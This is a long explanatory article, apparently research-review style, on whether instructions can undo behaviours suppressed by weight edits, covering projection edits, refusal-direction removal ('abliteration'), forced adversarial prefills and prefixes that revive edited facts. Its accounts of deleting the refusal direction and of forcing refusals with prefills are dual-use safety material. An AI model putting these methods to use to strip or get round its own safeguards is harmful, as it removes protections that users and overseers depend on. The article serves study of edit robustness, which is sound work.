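# Can user instructions override behaviours suppressed by weight edits in language models?

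## Removing a behaviour by editing a model's weights

A language model produces text by repeated arithmetic on a very large set of numbers called its weights. Training sets the weights, and nothing a user types changes them. A weight edit is a permanent, targeted change to some of the weights, made after training to alter one behaviour. Researchers have used weight edits to suppress behaviours such as flattering the user, lying on request or leaning to one political side. An edited model still receives instructions and has been trained to follow them, so a user might be able to get the suppressed behaviour back by asking for it in plain words.

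*LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. A model receives an instruction to agree with the user unconditionally, and the user asks whether remote work is always better than working on site. The original model agrees. After the researchers alter its weights, the model gives a balanced answer to the same question under the same instruction, so the suppression has held. If the instruction had made the altered model agree again, that would have been an override. Leakage, which needs a separate test, is when the altered model flatters users without being instructed to.

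In the example, the order to agree is in the system prompt, the text that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. The question is in the user prompt, which is what the person types. A developer who dislikes flattery could ask for honesty in the system prompt instead of editing the weights. But Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* that this defence disappears when the party giving the unwanted order also controls the system prompt. Changing the prompt can't remove a weight edit, though an instruction in the prompt may still counteract its effect.

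### Activations and the residual stream

The weights stay fixed, but the activations change with every prompt. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from the text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a stack of layers does this computation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in the form that the algebra of weight edits relies on. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and adds its output back through another, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A recent review of interpretability research, *Understanding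 AI from the Inside* (2026), still uses this account and, like the 2021 paper, leaves out a normalisation step that can mostly be folded into the neighbouring maps.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so what one layer writes stays there until another writes its opposite. The stream's vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so it can hold many kinds of information at once. If flattery corresponds to one direction in that vector space, a researcher could in principle stop the layers from writing along it without changing what they write in other directions.

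### Finding a direction

A direction is a unit vector in the residual stream along which activations differ when a behaviour is present and when it is absent. Researchers commonly find one by taking a difference in means. For flattery they would write one set of prompts, D⁺, that draws the behaviour out, and another, D⁻, with the same questions but a request for honest answers. They run the model on both sets, record the stream vector h at the same point in each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

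v = (mean of h over D⁺) − (mean of h over D⁻)

d = v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction. Each layer has its own v, so researchers test the candidates and keep those that work best.

The topics of the questions occur in both sets, so they largely cancel in the subtraction. Any other systematic difference between the sets remains, including unintended ones. If the flattering prompts are also longer or more excited in tone, d will capture some of that too. The method also assumes that the behaviour varies along a straight line. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that many features fit this assumption but some do not. For example, models represent the days of the week in a circle.

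### The projection edit

The dot product d·h measures how far a stream vector h reaches along d. A projection subtracts some or all of that reach:

h' = h − a·d(d·h)

The factor a sets the strength of the removal, from just above 0 to 1 for full removal. For example, in two dimensions, suppose d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and h = (2, 1). Then d·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Full removal subtracts 2d = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with d is 0. Half removal (a = 0.5) subtracts d and leaves (1.4, 0.2), whose dot product with d is 1. Neither operation changes the part of h at right angles to d.

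A researcher can carry out this subtraction every time the model runs, or once and for all in the weights. Suppose a matrix W writes to the stream by turning an input z into h = Wz. Substituting Wz for h gives

h' = Wz − a·d(dᵀWz) = (W − a·d(dᵀW))z

where dᵀ is d written as a row. So the edited matrix

W' = W − a·d(dᵀW)

produces, for every possible input, exactly the vector that the subtraction would have produced. The researcher stores W' in place of W, and the model runs as before with no extra step. A projection edit is a weight edit of this form, one that stops layers from writing along a chosen direction, fully or in part.

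The weight edit and the live intervention agree for the output of a single matrix, but the stream is a sum of many outputs. They still agree under full removal (a = 1), because if no matrix writes anything along d, the sum contains nothing along d. Under partial removal, the same a can produce effects of different strength. Suppose a = ½ and each of two layers writes one unit along d before removal, whichever method is used. The edited matrices write half a unit each, for a total of one unit. Halving the running stream after each layer instead leaves ½ after the first layer and ¾ (half of 1½) after the second, because this halves the first layer's contribution twice. Partial removal also leaves a component along d that an instruction may enlarge.

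*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced the projection edit. The paper studied refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests, in 13 openly available chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing one direction largely switched refusal off, and adding it made a model refuse even a harmless request to list the benefits of yoga. Refusal is still the behaviour most studied with projection edits, so studies of refusal provide much of what researchers know about how precise these edits are.

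### Other ways to suppress a behaviour

A projection edit starts from a direction in the stream. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues start from individual weights and rescale a selection of them. Their main application concerns lying on request. They run a model on paired prompts, for instance 25 general-knowledge questions with an instruction to answer falsely and the same 25 with an instruction to answer truthfully. Each weight multiplies one input channel, that is, one entry of the vector entering its matrix, and the researchers measure how active each channel is under the two instructions. In the setting for lying, a channel gets a positive contrast only if it is more than about 2.7 times as active under the order to lie. They score each weight by its magnitude times this contrast, select the top 4 per cent in each matrix, and apply

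W' = W ⊙ (1 + αM)

Here M holds a 1 for every selected weight and a 0 for every other, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Setting α = −0.5 halves a selected weight, α = −1 sets it to zero, and values below −1 flip its sign. The prompts asking for lies were somewhat longer than their counterparts, which alone could have made channels look more active. By the paper's calculation, length could explain a ratio of at most 1.26, well below the paper's threshold. The edit isn't defined by a single direction, so the algebra of projection gives no guarantee about what an instruction can still do to the edited model.

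Activation steering changes a model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes picking a concept, computing a vector for its direction, and adding that vector to the activations at chosen layers. Subtracting the vector discourages the behaviour. Applying the projection formula to activations during generation is also steering. Whoever runs the model can switch steering off, which matters when the weights are public. Steering by addition also differs mathematically from a weight edit because it shifts every activation by the same constant. Glass and colleagues explain that no edit of W can reproduce a constant shift, since Wz depends on z. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a broader equivalence between changing weights and changing activations, but it holds only to first order and may fail when the changes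 are large. A steering result is therefore weak evidence about a weight edit, except in the case of projection, where the equivalence is exact.

Li and colleagues suppressed flattery by further training, which moves many weights in small steps towards a target, so no short formula describes the outcome. Their method, PACE, first computes a direction from pairs of replies to the same questions, one showing the unwanted persona and one showing a desirable counterpart. The model is then given an instruction that asks for the unwanted persona, and training pushes its internal state below a set boundary along that direction. Training also pulls the rest of the state towards the one that goes with the desirable reply, so that the model can still answer sensibly. The training examples contain orders to show the unwanted behaviour, which is a reason to expect more resistance to such orders than from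 an edit computed without them, but not proof.

### Would any direction have done?

If the behaviour fades after a researcher removes d, d may have carried the behaviour, or the model may react this way to any disturbance of its weights. Researchers usually check this with a random-direction control, in which they remove a random unit vector by the same procedure and compare the results. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to d. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0 ± 0.02 between the two in one model, where 1 would mean the same orientation. If d carries the behaviour, removing the random vector should leave the behaviour nearly intact.

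Editing a model's weights often removes a behaviour. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing the fitted direction cut the number of derailed replies from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the material and from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed replies. The random removal changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 replies in each half but had little or no effect on how many derailed. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports a similar contrast for concepts rather than behaviours. Removing a concept's own direction reduced the model's internal separation of that concept by 66.3 per cent on average, compared with a chance-level reduction for ten random directions. That comparison excludes cases in which removing the concept's direction had no effect or the wrong effect, so the average is higher than it would be if they were included.

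A random vector can disturb a model more or less than a steering vector of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) addresses this in experiments on activation steering. One control uses random vectors that change the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real steering vectors do. Another uses directions computed from the original examples with their labels shuffled. Both controls had almost no effect on the target behaviours, while the real directions clearly shifted them, but each control used only 20 sampled directions.

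However, random directions are not always harmless. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), they rarely steered a model at a constant strength, but they became competitive with purpose-built directions on six of 11 tasks when the strength varied with the context. A more direct warning for weight edits comes from *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026). Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim forced the opening words of a model's reply so that it continued with text it would normally have declined to write, then asked it, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The recognition gap is the share of ordinary replies that the model says it intended minus the same share for forced replies. A large gap means that the model treats the forced text differently from its own.

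The researchers suspected that this ability came from refusal. They applied a full projection edit against the refusal direction and measured the gap again on 1,085 prompts. For comparison, they applied the same edit against ten random directions, one at a time. The table gives the gap in percentage points, with the range over the ten random directions in brackets.

| Model | Unedited | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
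|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 (6.0 to 15.8) |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 (3.8 to 7.3) |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 (−4.4 to −1.8) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 (1.0 to 6.4) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 (14.7 to 19.9) |

The random-direction control behaved as hoped only on Gemma-3-27B. On Qwen3-14B, a random direction closed the gap as thoroughly as the refusal direction, and on the other three models it closed 60 to 77 per cent of the gap. Without this control, the researchers could have credited the refusal direction with the whole drop. They conclude instead that the direction is sufficient to account for the gap but is not its only mediator.

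The gap between the two rates is an imperfect measure because it can close in more than one way. On Qwen3-14B, the refusal edit lowered the claim rate for ordinary replies from 83.9 to 74.1 per cent and raised the rate for forced replies from 42.1 to 73.6 per cent. After the random edits, both rates were high, at 84.8 and 87.6 per cent, so nearly the same score reflected a different change in behaviour. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the results, since accuracy on a standard knowledge test changed by no more than 2.1 per cent under either edit. However, the study covers only one fragile ability, in English, and its control has five informative models, one of which (Gemma-3-12B) never yielded a clean refusal direction. The results are no evidence that random edits commonly remove flattery or lying, but they are a reason to ask for a random-edit control before concluding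 that editing a particular direction caused a change in behaviour.

### Side effects far from the target

An edit can also change things that nobody set out to measure. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this on stock-market forecasts. "Abliteration" is the informal name for deleting the refusal direction from a model's weights. He compared two open models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, with edited versions from a single outside publisher. Every model read the same analysts' briefs and the same debate transcript, then predicted whether a share would rise or fall, gave its confidence as a number, and wrote a sentence arguing against its own prediction. With 60 Warsaw shares, 18 weeks and five samples of each decision, the four models made 21,600 decisions. Weekly share-price movements are close to random, so a steady difference between two models suggests a difference in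 inclination rather than skill. The unedited models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

Even so, the edited models were more optimistic, as Fafuła had predicted in a forecast registered in advance. The share of upward calls rose by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. A rising market cannot explain the difference, because both models in each pair were tested on the same market and the gap persisted in weeks when prices fell. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence rose by 0.109 for Qwen and fell by a tiny but statistically significant 0.008 for Gemma. Knowing the edit alone would not have been enough to predict whether confidence would rise or fall.

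Fafuła's two other registered predictions produced weaker evidence. He expected the edit to reduce the share of decisions with very low stated confidence, but hardly any model stated confidence that low, so the result was uninformative. The prediction about words of doubt depended on a word list that he fixed only after the run, so he treats the drop he found in both models as exploratory. The study covers one task, in Polish, with one assigned role, over 18 weeks of a mostly rising market. The publisher's exact procedure is not fully public. Fafuła also discarded an early run of the edited Gemma and collected those decisions again, because an outdated template in the published files had garbled the system prompt.

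The experiment did not include a version of each model with a random direction removed. It shows that these edited models decide differently from the originals, but not whether the difference comes from removing the refusal direction specifically or from editing the weights at all.

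## How an instruction can work against an edit

An instruction in the prompt can affect an edited model only by changing its activations, including the inputs z to the edited matrices. Whether it can restore a suppressed behaviour depends on what those matrices can still output when z changes, and on whether other parts of the model can produce the same behaviour.

For a projection edit, algebra settles part of the question. Multiply the edited matrix W' by any input z and measure the result along d:

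d·(W'z) = (1 − a)(d·(Wz))

The right-hand side is what the unedited matrix would have written along d for the same input, multiplied by 1 − a. If that factor is zero, the edited matrix writes nothing along d for any input, but otherwise an instruction may still increase the output along d by changing the input.

### Full and partial removal

Under full removal (a = 1), the factor is zero for every z. If a researcher edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream this way, the stream has no component along d, and no wording of the prompt can create one. If the behaviour still returns, later layers must be producing it from some other part of the stream.

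If an edit removes only part of what the matrices write along d, an instruction can make up the loss by causing them to write more along d. In the earlier example, d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), so h has a component of 2 along d. Suppose an instruction changes the input so that the unedited matrix would write an extra 2d. Its output would then be (3.2, 2.6), with a component of 4 along d. Half removal (a = 0.5) subtracts 2d and leaves (2, 1), which is the original vector. Full removal subtracts 4d and leaves (0.8, −0.6), the same result as without the instruction.

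More generally, if the matrix would have written c units along d, an instruction has to add ac/(1 − a) units before removal to get back to c. That is c when a = 0.5, 9c when a = 0.9 and 99c when a = 0.99. A strong partial edit could therefore work as well as a full one in practice, if no ordinary request adds that much. The later experiments on emotions and programming languages measure how much requests add, since the algebra can't determine it.

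Partial edits are common enough for this to matter. Glass and colleagues fully removed the refusal direction from three Llama models but only partially removed it from Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, tuning the strength separately for each layer. They report that tuning usually suppresses the target at least as precisely and disturbs unrelated prompts less.

The calculation also holds each matrix's input fixed, but in a real model later layers read a stream that the edit has already altered, and they may respond to the alteration. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write in seven families of open models. In five of them, a layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Changing the strength of the earlier layer's contribution made the next layer adjust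 its correction to match.

Some invented numbers show what this could do to a partial edit. Suppose one layer writes 2 units along d and the next subtracts a fifth of that, leaving 1.6. After half removal in both layers, the first writes 1 unit. The second would subtract 0.2, but its own matrix is edited too, so it subtracts 0.1. The total is 0.9, or 56 per cent of the original instead of 50. If the second layer had added a fifth instead, 46 per cent would remain. Patrawala and colleagues find both correction and reinforcement, in different parts of the activation space, so nobody can tell in advance which will apply to a given behaviour's direction. Under full removal the effect disappears, because both layers write nothing along d.

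### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee for full removal covers only the edited matrices. Each layer of a transformer has two parts that write to the stream: attention, which brings in information from other token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Arditi and colleagues list the output matrices of both, plus the token embedding matrix and, in models that have one, the matrix that encodes each token's position. Any of these that is left unedited can still write along d, and how strongly it does so depends on the prompt.

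Experiments on erasing knowledge suggest that leaving the embeddings unedited can weaken a weight edit. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tried to remove what two models knew about 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter. One of their weight edits projects concept-related directions out of the MLP matrices and leaves attention and the embeddings unchanged. This edit reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concepts from 84.4 to 43.8 per cent, still well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. When the researchers also subtracted concept-related features from the embeddings of at most 174 tokens per concept, accuracy fell to 29.1 per cent. On Gemma-2-2B, the extra step lowered accuracy less, from 43.7 to 37.7 per cent.

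Used without any MLP edit, the embedding edit lowered Llama's accuracy to 45.8 per cent. Random noise scaled to the size of the edits and added to the same embeddings left accuracy at 76.9 per cent, so the embedding edit did not work merely by damaging the tokens. It removes its own features rather than the directions taken out of the MLPs, so this isn't a clean test of the algebra for a single d. Still, the result means that editing the MLPs is a weak basis for assuming that a prompt can't reach what was removed.

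The form of the question also mattered. After the MLP edit alone, Llama got 10.7 per cent of the same questions right when it had to write the answer itself, down from 67.1 per cent before the edit. Lucky guesses account for part of the gap between 10.7 per cent and the 43.8 per cent it scored on multiple choice. But a model that can't produce an answer may still recognise it in the prompt, and a test that uses only one format could miss that.

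Bias terms leave a smaller gap in the edit. A bias is a constant vector b that some models add to a matrix's output. Projecting W doesn't change b, so if b has a component of half a unit along d, it adds that half unit to the stream on every prompt. An instruction can't enlarge a constant, so it can make little direct use of the bias, but the stream's component along d is no longer zero. Arditi and colleagues therefore project the biases too.

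Some recent models also rescale what a layer has computed before adding it to the stream. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models, gives the attention step as

h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))

where x is the stream before the step. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, its gain. The MLP step has the same form. Gemma 3 models also normalise after both attention and the MLP, according to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026). Older designs normalise only the input to each part, which changes z and so leaves the algebra intact. Normalising the output comes after the edited matrix has done its work, and it can undo some of it.

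Under partial removal, the division undoes some of the edit. Half removal turned (2, 1) into the shorter vector (1.4, 0.2). Rescaling both to the same length stretches the edited vector more, so its component along d ends up at 79 per cent of its original value instead of 50. Under full removal, the division is harmless, but unequal gains can restore a component along d. For example, (0.8, −0.6) has no component along d, but gains of 1 and 2 turn it into (0.8, −1.2), whose dot product with d is −0.48. The edited matrix and the gains together then write along d again, by an amount that depends on the prompt. A researcher can correct this by multiplying each entry of d by its gain, scaling the result to length 1, and projecting the matrix against that vector instead of d. A script written for older designs won't make this change automatically.

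Even an edit with none of these gaps guarantees only that d is absent, and the model may have other ways to produce the behaviour. Patrawala and colleagues point to earlier work on self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate when researchers delete earlier ones. Training can apparently restore a behaviour by other routes too. In experiments by Glass and colleagues, refusals often returned after training that put back almost none of what the edit had removed. Only a test on the edited model can show whether an instruction alone can have the same effect.

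### Adding up the odds

The algebra describes vectors, but a user cares about how often the behaviour appears. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) connects the two by treating a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as a particular persona, and responded accordingly. In this account, activation steering changes the model's initial belief, and the prompt supplies evidence for or against the concept.

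The account is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by a factor for the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For a prompt containing N worked examples of the behaviour, the researchers' formula is, with one letter changed to avoid a clash,

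log-odds = b + km + γN^(1 − α)

Here b is the model's initial leaning, m is the length of the steering vector added (negative if it works against the behaviour) and k is the effect of each unit of steering. The last term is the evidence from the examples, where γ sets how much they count and α makes each further example count for less than the one before. Steering is a separate added term because the model's log-odds for the concept are assumed to rise linearly with the residual stream's component along a direction. Adding a fixed vector along that direction then shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt.

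To test this, the researchers used five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. Three sets describe unpleasant personalities (psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic), and two describe beliefs (moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning). Training normally makes models avoid such answers. The researchers put up to 128 questions in the prompt, each with the answer that fits the persona, while steering the model towards or away from that persona at various strengths. They measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new question.

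As the number of examples grew, the probability stayed low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. The rise came after fewer examples when the researchers steered the model towards the persona, and after more when they steered it away. They fitted the formula's four constants to the results for some steering strengths, then used the formula to predict the results for others. On Llama-3.1-8B, predictions and results correlated at 0.98 on average over the five sets. The correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which took on a persona after only a few examples. It was 0.96 on a different kind of task, in which models had to learn from examples that the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news had been swapped.

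The formula also predicts where the persona's answer becomes more likely than its opposite. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

N = [−(km + b)/γ]^(1/(1 − α))

These predicted crossing points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97 on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and at 0.91 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The number of examples needed grows as a power of the deficit they must overcome. If α is 0.5, for example, the exponent is 2, so doubling the deficit quadruples the number. The number is still finite, so on this account steering of any fixed strength can increase how many examples it takes to bring a behaviour back, but cannot stop enough examples from doing so.

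The fit is impressive, but it describes average behaviour, and many smooth S-shaped curves would correlate well with data like these. It also holds only over a limited range. When the researchers steered much harder, the model's answers drifted towards 50-50 even with very long prompts, which looks more like the model breaking down than a change in its beliefs. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

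An invented example shows how the effects of an edit and a request would add up. Suppose a model flatters its users with probability 0.90. The odds are 9 to 1, so the log-odds are about 2.2. An edit that lowers the log-odds by 4 brings them to −1.8, a probability of 0.14. A request for flattery that raises them by 3 then brings them to 1.2, a probability of 0.77, which reverses most of the edit's effect. The same request given to the unedited model would have raised the probability only from 0.90 to 0.99. A large jump in percentage points after an edit therefore doesn't show that the edit made the model more sensitive to the request. The jump may be larger only because the edit lowered the starting probability, which left more room for an increase.

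Applying the account to instructions and weight edits goes beyond the evidence in two ways, because Bigelow and colleagues tested steering and used prompts that supplied worked examples. A plain instruction to behave in some way may well act like strong evidence, but that is an inference.

I expect the sum to be least reliable for projection edits. Steering shifts the log-odds by a constant, whereas a projection removes a share of what the matrices write, including what they write in response to the request. If the request in the example acts only along d and the edit is a half removal, the request's contribution shrinks from 3 to 1.5 and the probability rises to 0.42 rather than 0.77. Under a full removal with the same initial reduction of 4 in the log-odds, the request would add nothing and the probability would stay at 0.14. Requests that act partly through other directions would fall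 in between.

### Edited facts that revert

A related problem has appeared with weight edits that change facts. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) changed single facts in three models. For example, they edited a model to complete "Tim Cook is employed by" with "BBC" instead of "Apple". An edited model usually gives the new answer when it receives the question alone. The researchers then added text before the same question to see whether the old answer would come back.

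The prefixes were of three kinds. The first is a summary of up to three sentences from Wikipedia about the old answer, such as a description of Toronto before a question about a company whose headquarters the edit had changed from Toronto to London. The second repeats the old answer, such as "Apple" ten times. The third is a question that contains the old fact, such as whether Microsoft created Internet Explorer 10, which the edit had credited to IBM.

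The researchers compared seven ways of editing facts from two standard collections. FT is ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact, and MEND uses a trained auxiliary network to calculate the weight change. ROME and MEMIT find where a fact seems to be stored and change the weights there, and PMET, r-ROME and AlphaEdit are later methods of the same family. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8B went back to its old answer on facts from CounterFact, one of the two collections.

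| Method | Wikipedia summary | Old answer repeated | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| MEND | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| ROME | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| PMET | 70 | 67 | 39 |
| r-ROME | 55 | 64 | 40 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 35 |

Without a prefix, each of these methods made the new answer more probable than the old one in at least 95 per cent of cases. AlphaEdit did so in 100 per cent of cases and also had the highest reversion rates for two of the three prefixes. Across all the models and both collections of facts, reversion rates ranged from 19 to 89 per cent and depended heavily on the model. MEMIT's rate with the repeated answer was 31 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and 79 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B.

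To build the test sets, Xie and colleagues edited facts with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and kept only cases in which a prefix had already brought the old answer back under at least one of the three. These rates therefore overstate how often edited facts revert in general, by an unknown amount. The selection doesn't obviously explain why PMET and AlphaEdit did worse than ROME with the Wikipedia summaries, since neither method was used to choose the cases.

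None of the prefixes is an instruction to ignore the edit or give the old answer, so these are cases of leakage rather than override. But all of them contain the old answer, and language models tend to repeat words from their prompts, so some of what looks like an old fact resurfacing may be copying.

To find out how a prefix affects the model internally, Xie and colleagues ran the model with and without one. They copied the stream vector at one token from the run with the prefix into the run without it, one layer at a time, and checked how the answer changed. Copying from early layers at the last token of the subject (the end of "Tim Cook", say) made the new answer less likely. Copying from late layers at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next word, made the old answer more likely than the new one.

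The prefix therefore seems to have two effects. In early layers, it hinders the build-up of the new fact at the subject, but the old answer doesn't overtake the new one there. Later, at the end of the prompt, it brings in the old answer, apparently through attention. The researchers applied the model's output step to intermediate vectors to turn them into word probabilities. The MLPs' outputs gave the old answer a lower probability than their inputs did, while the outputs of certain late attention layers gave it a much higher one. When the researchers set the output of those attention layers to zero and repeated the copying, the old answer no longer overtook the new one.

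ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights (*The Geometry of Learning*, 2026), so every attention layer keeps its original output matrix. If a context activates the right attention layers, they can bring back the old answer without using the edited weights.

The researchers narrowed the effect down to some of the heads that work in parallel within each attention layer. They switched off each head whose output, when translated into words, gave the old answer a probability above 0.1. On Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57 to 36 per cent and the new answer's rose from 16 to 21 per cent. The results were similar for MEMIT and for the two Qwen models. The old answer remained ahead on average in all six combinations of model and editing method, so these heads account for a good part of the effect but not all of it.

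Xie and colleagues split the output matrix of each important head into its singular vectors, perpendicular directions that together make up everything the head can write. In one head of the ROME-edited Llama, a tenth of these directions was enough to put the old answer among the five most likely words in 72 per cent of cases, against 4 per cent for the new answer. In another head the figures were 10 and 0 per cent. Removing the most important tenth of the directions across the selected heads lowered the old answer's probability from 61 to 49 per cent. They conclude that these directions hold the original knowledge. But a head that copies "Apple" from the prompt would also write something that translates to "Apple", so I don't think this measurement can distinguish a stored fact from a copied word.

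Their last experiment bears on that doubt. They made Llama-3.2-3B forget particular subjects through further training rather than a targeted weight edit. They then used an automatic search to find a string of text that, when added to a question, made the model give the forgotten answer. Such a string need not contain the answer. Late attention heads were again active, though much more weakly, and removing the top tenth of their important directions lowered the answer's probability from 54 to 29 per cent. This is some evidence that these heads can recover information the prompt doesn't supply, but it rests on 50 questions about 26 subjects, all chosen because the search had succeeded.

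## Orders to lie and to be sexist, given to an edited model

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested explicit orders, unlike the prefixes that brought edited facts back, which were not instructions. They edited models to stop them lying on request, then ordered the edited models to lie and counted how often they answered honestly. They did the same for sexist answers, with a separate edit and separate orders. In a typical test, they used the system prompt to order Llama-3.1-8B to deceive whoever asked the next question, and the user then stated that neon is a gas in its standard state. The unedited model replied that neon is a liquid at room temperature. The edited model, given the same order, confirmed that the statement is correct.

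### Choosing which weights to change

The method starts from the paired prompts described earlier, which tell the model to answer the same questions either falsely or truthfully. Some versions of the set ask for a falsehood outright, while others present it as fiction or as an honest mistake. Some replace the questions with true-or-false statements. The researchers tried five versions and chose one for each model and benchmark.

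The scoring of weights builds on a method for shrinking models. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) finds weights that a model can do without by multiplying each weight's magnitude by the typical size of its input. Suppose a neuron adds up two inputs with weights of 1 and 2. If the first input is typically 100 and the second is typically 1, the smaller weight contributes 100 to the sum and the larger weight only 2, so the larger weight is more expendable.

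Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues keep this product but replace the activity with a contrast between the two orders. For each prompt, they collect a channel's values at every token and take the length of the resulting vector. If n_F is the average length over prompts that order a falsehood, and n_T the average over prompts that order the truth, the contrast is

c = v·n_F − (1 − v)·n_T, where v = r/(1 + r)

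and a weight w in that channel gets the score |w|·c. The constant r sets how one-sided a channel must be, because c is positive only if n_F is more than 1/r times n_T. For lying, r is 0.37, which gives the threshold of about 2.7 mentioned earlier. A channel with n_F = 6 and n_T = 2 passes, since c = 0.27 × 6 − 0.73 × 2 = 0.16. With n_T = 3 it would fail, at −0.57. A weight of −0.5 in the passing channel scores 0.08.

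The researchers then multiply the top-scoring 4 per cent of weights in each attention and MLP matrix by 1 + α, and leave the embeddings unchanged. For lying, they mostly settle on values of α between −1, which sets the weights to zero, and −1.25, which reverses their sign and reduces them to a quarter of their size.

The edit is smaller than the figure of 4 per cent suggests. Only 0.1 to 0.8 per cent of the weights are in channels with a positive contrast, and most of the others that fill the quota are already close to zero. Editing only the positive-contrast weights gave the same average honest rate as the full edit, 85.0 per cent on one benchmark. Editing only the rest of the quota gave 65.1 per cent, about the same as no edit.

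*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) had already used the same rescaling formula, with a positive α, to make models more inventive. It ranks the weights separately for each of two sets of prompts and selects those in the top group for one set but not the other. This rule discards a large weight that reaches both top groups, even if its channel is far more active under one set of prompts. Scoring by the size of the contrast keeps such weights. In a matched comparison on four models, that change raised the share of honest answers by 13.6 percentage points.

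### Why this is not a projection edit

When the researchers later repeated the procedure with other prompt formats, every weight with a positive score was in an attention output matrix or an MLP output matrix. A projection edit changes the same matrices but restricts their possible outputs, while the contrast edit restricts their use of particular input channels. Suppose one entry of a matrix's output is 3x₁ + 3x₂, and orders to lie normally activate x₁. Deleting the first weight removes x₁'s effect on that entry, but an order phrased to activate x₂ instead would still produce the old output.

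The researchers derive a bound for their method. If an edit changes only positive-score weights, the upper limit on how much it directly disturbs a matrix's output is at most 0.37 times as high under orders to be truthful as under orders to lie. This is a reason to expect the edit to spare honest answers, but only a test can show whether an order to lie will fail.

They also tried something close to a full projection edit, computing a difference-in-means direction between orders to lie and orders to be truthful and projecting it out of every layer's output. Depending on the form of the order, the honest rate changed by −1 to +15 points on Phi-4-mini, +2 to +20 on Llama-3.1-8B, and −19 to +15 on Qwen2.5-7B. On Falcon3-3B it fell. Removing the direction did little to stop the orders from working, which suggests that the models could act on them through other parts of the residual stream. A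 better-chosen direction might have done more.

### Orders to lie

The main experiment tested one model from each of five families on two benchmarks. LIARS' BENCH has 537 items in which the system prompt orders the model to deceive the user about a factual statement, and 263 control items in which it orders honesty. AI Liar has 1,012 general-knowledge questions from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly when asked plainly. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues similarly first ask the unedited model each question without an order and treat its reply as its belief. The honest rate is the share of items with an order to lie on which the model still answers according to that belief.

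Half of the items served to choose settings and the other half to test them. A setting was eligible only if it met three limits:

- Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had to stay below 1.15 times its original value.
- The honest rate on the control items could fall by less than 5 points.
- Under orders to lie, the honest rate could fall by less than 5 points for statements the model believed true, and likewise for statements it believed false.

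The last limit catches edits that merely make a model say "true" more often. A keyword program graded the clear replies on LIARS' BENCH, and GPT-5.6 judged the rest. The keyword program graded all the replies on AI Liar.

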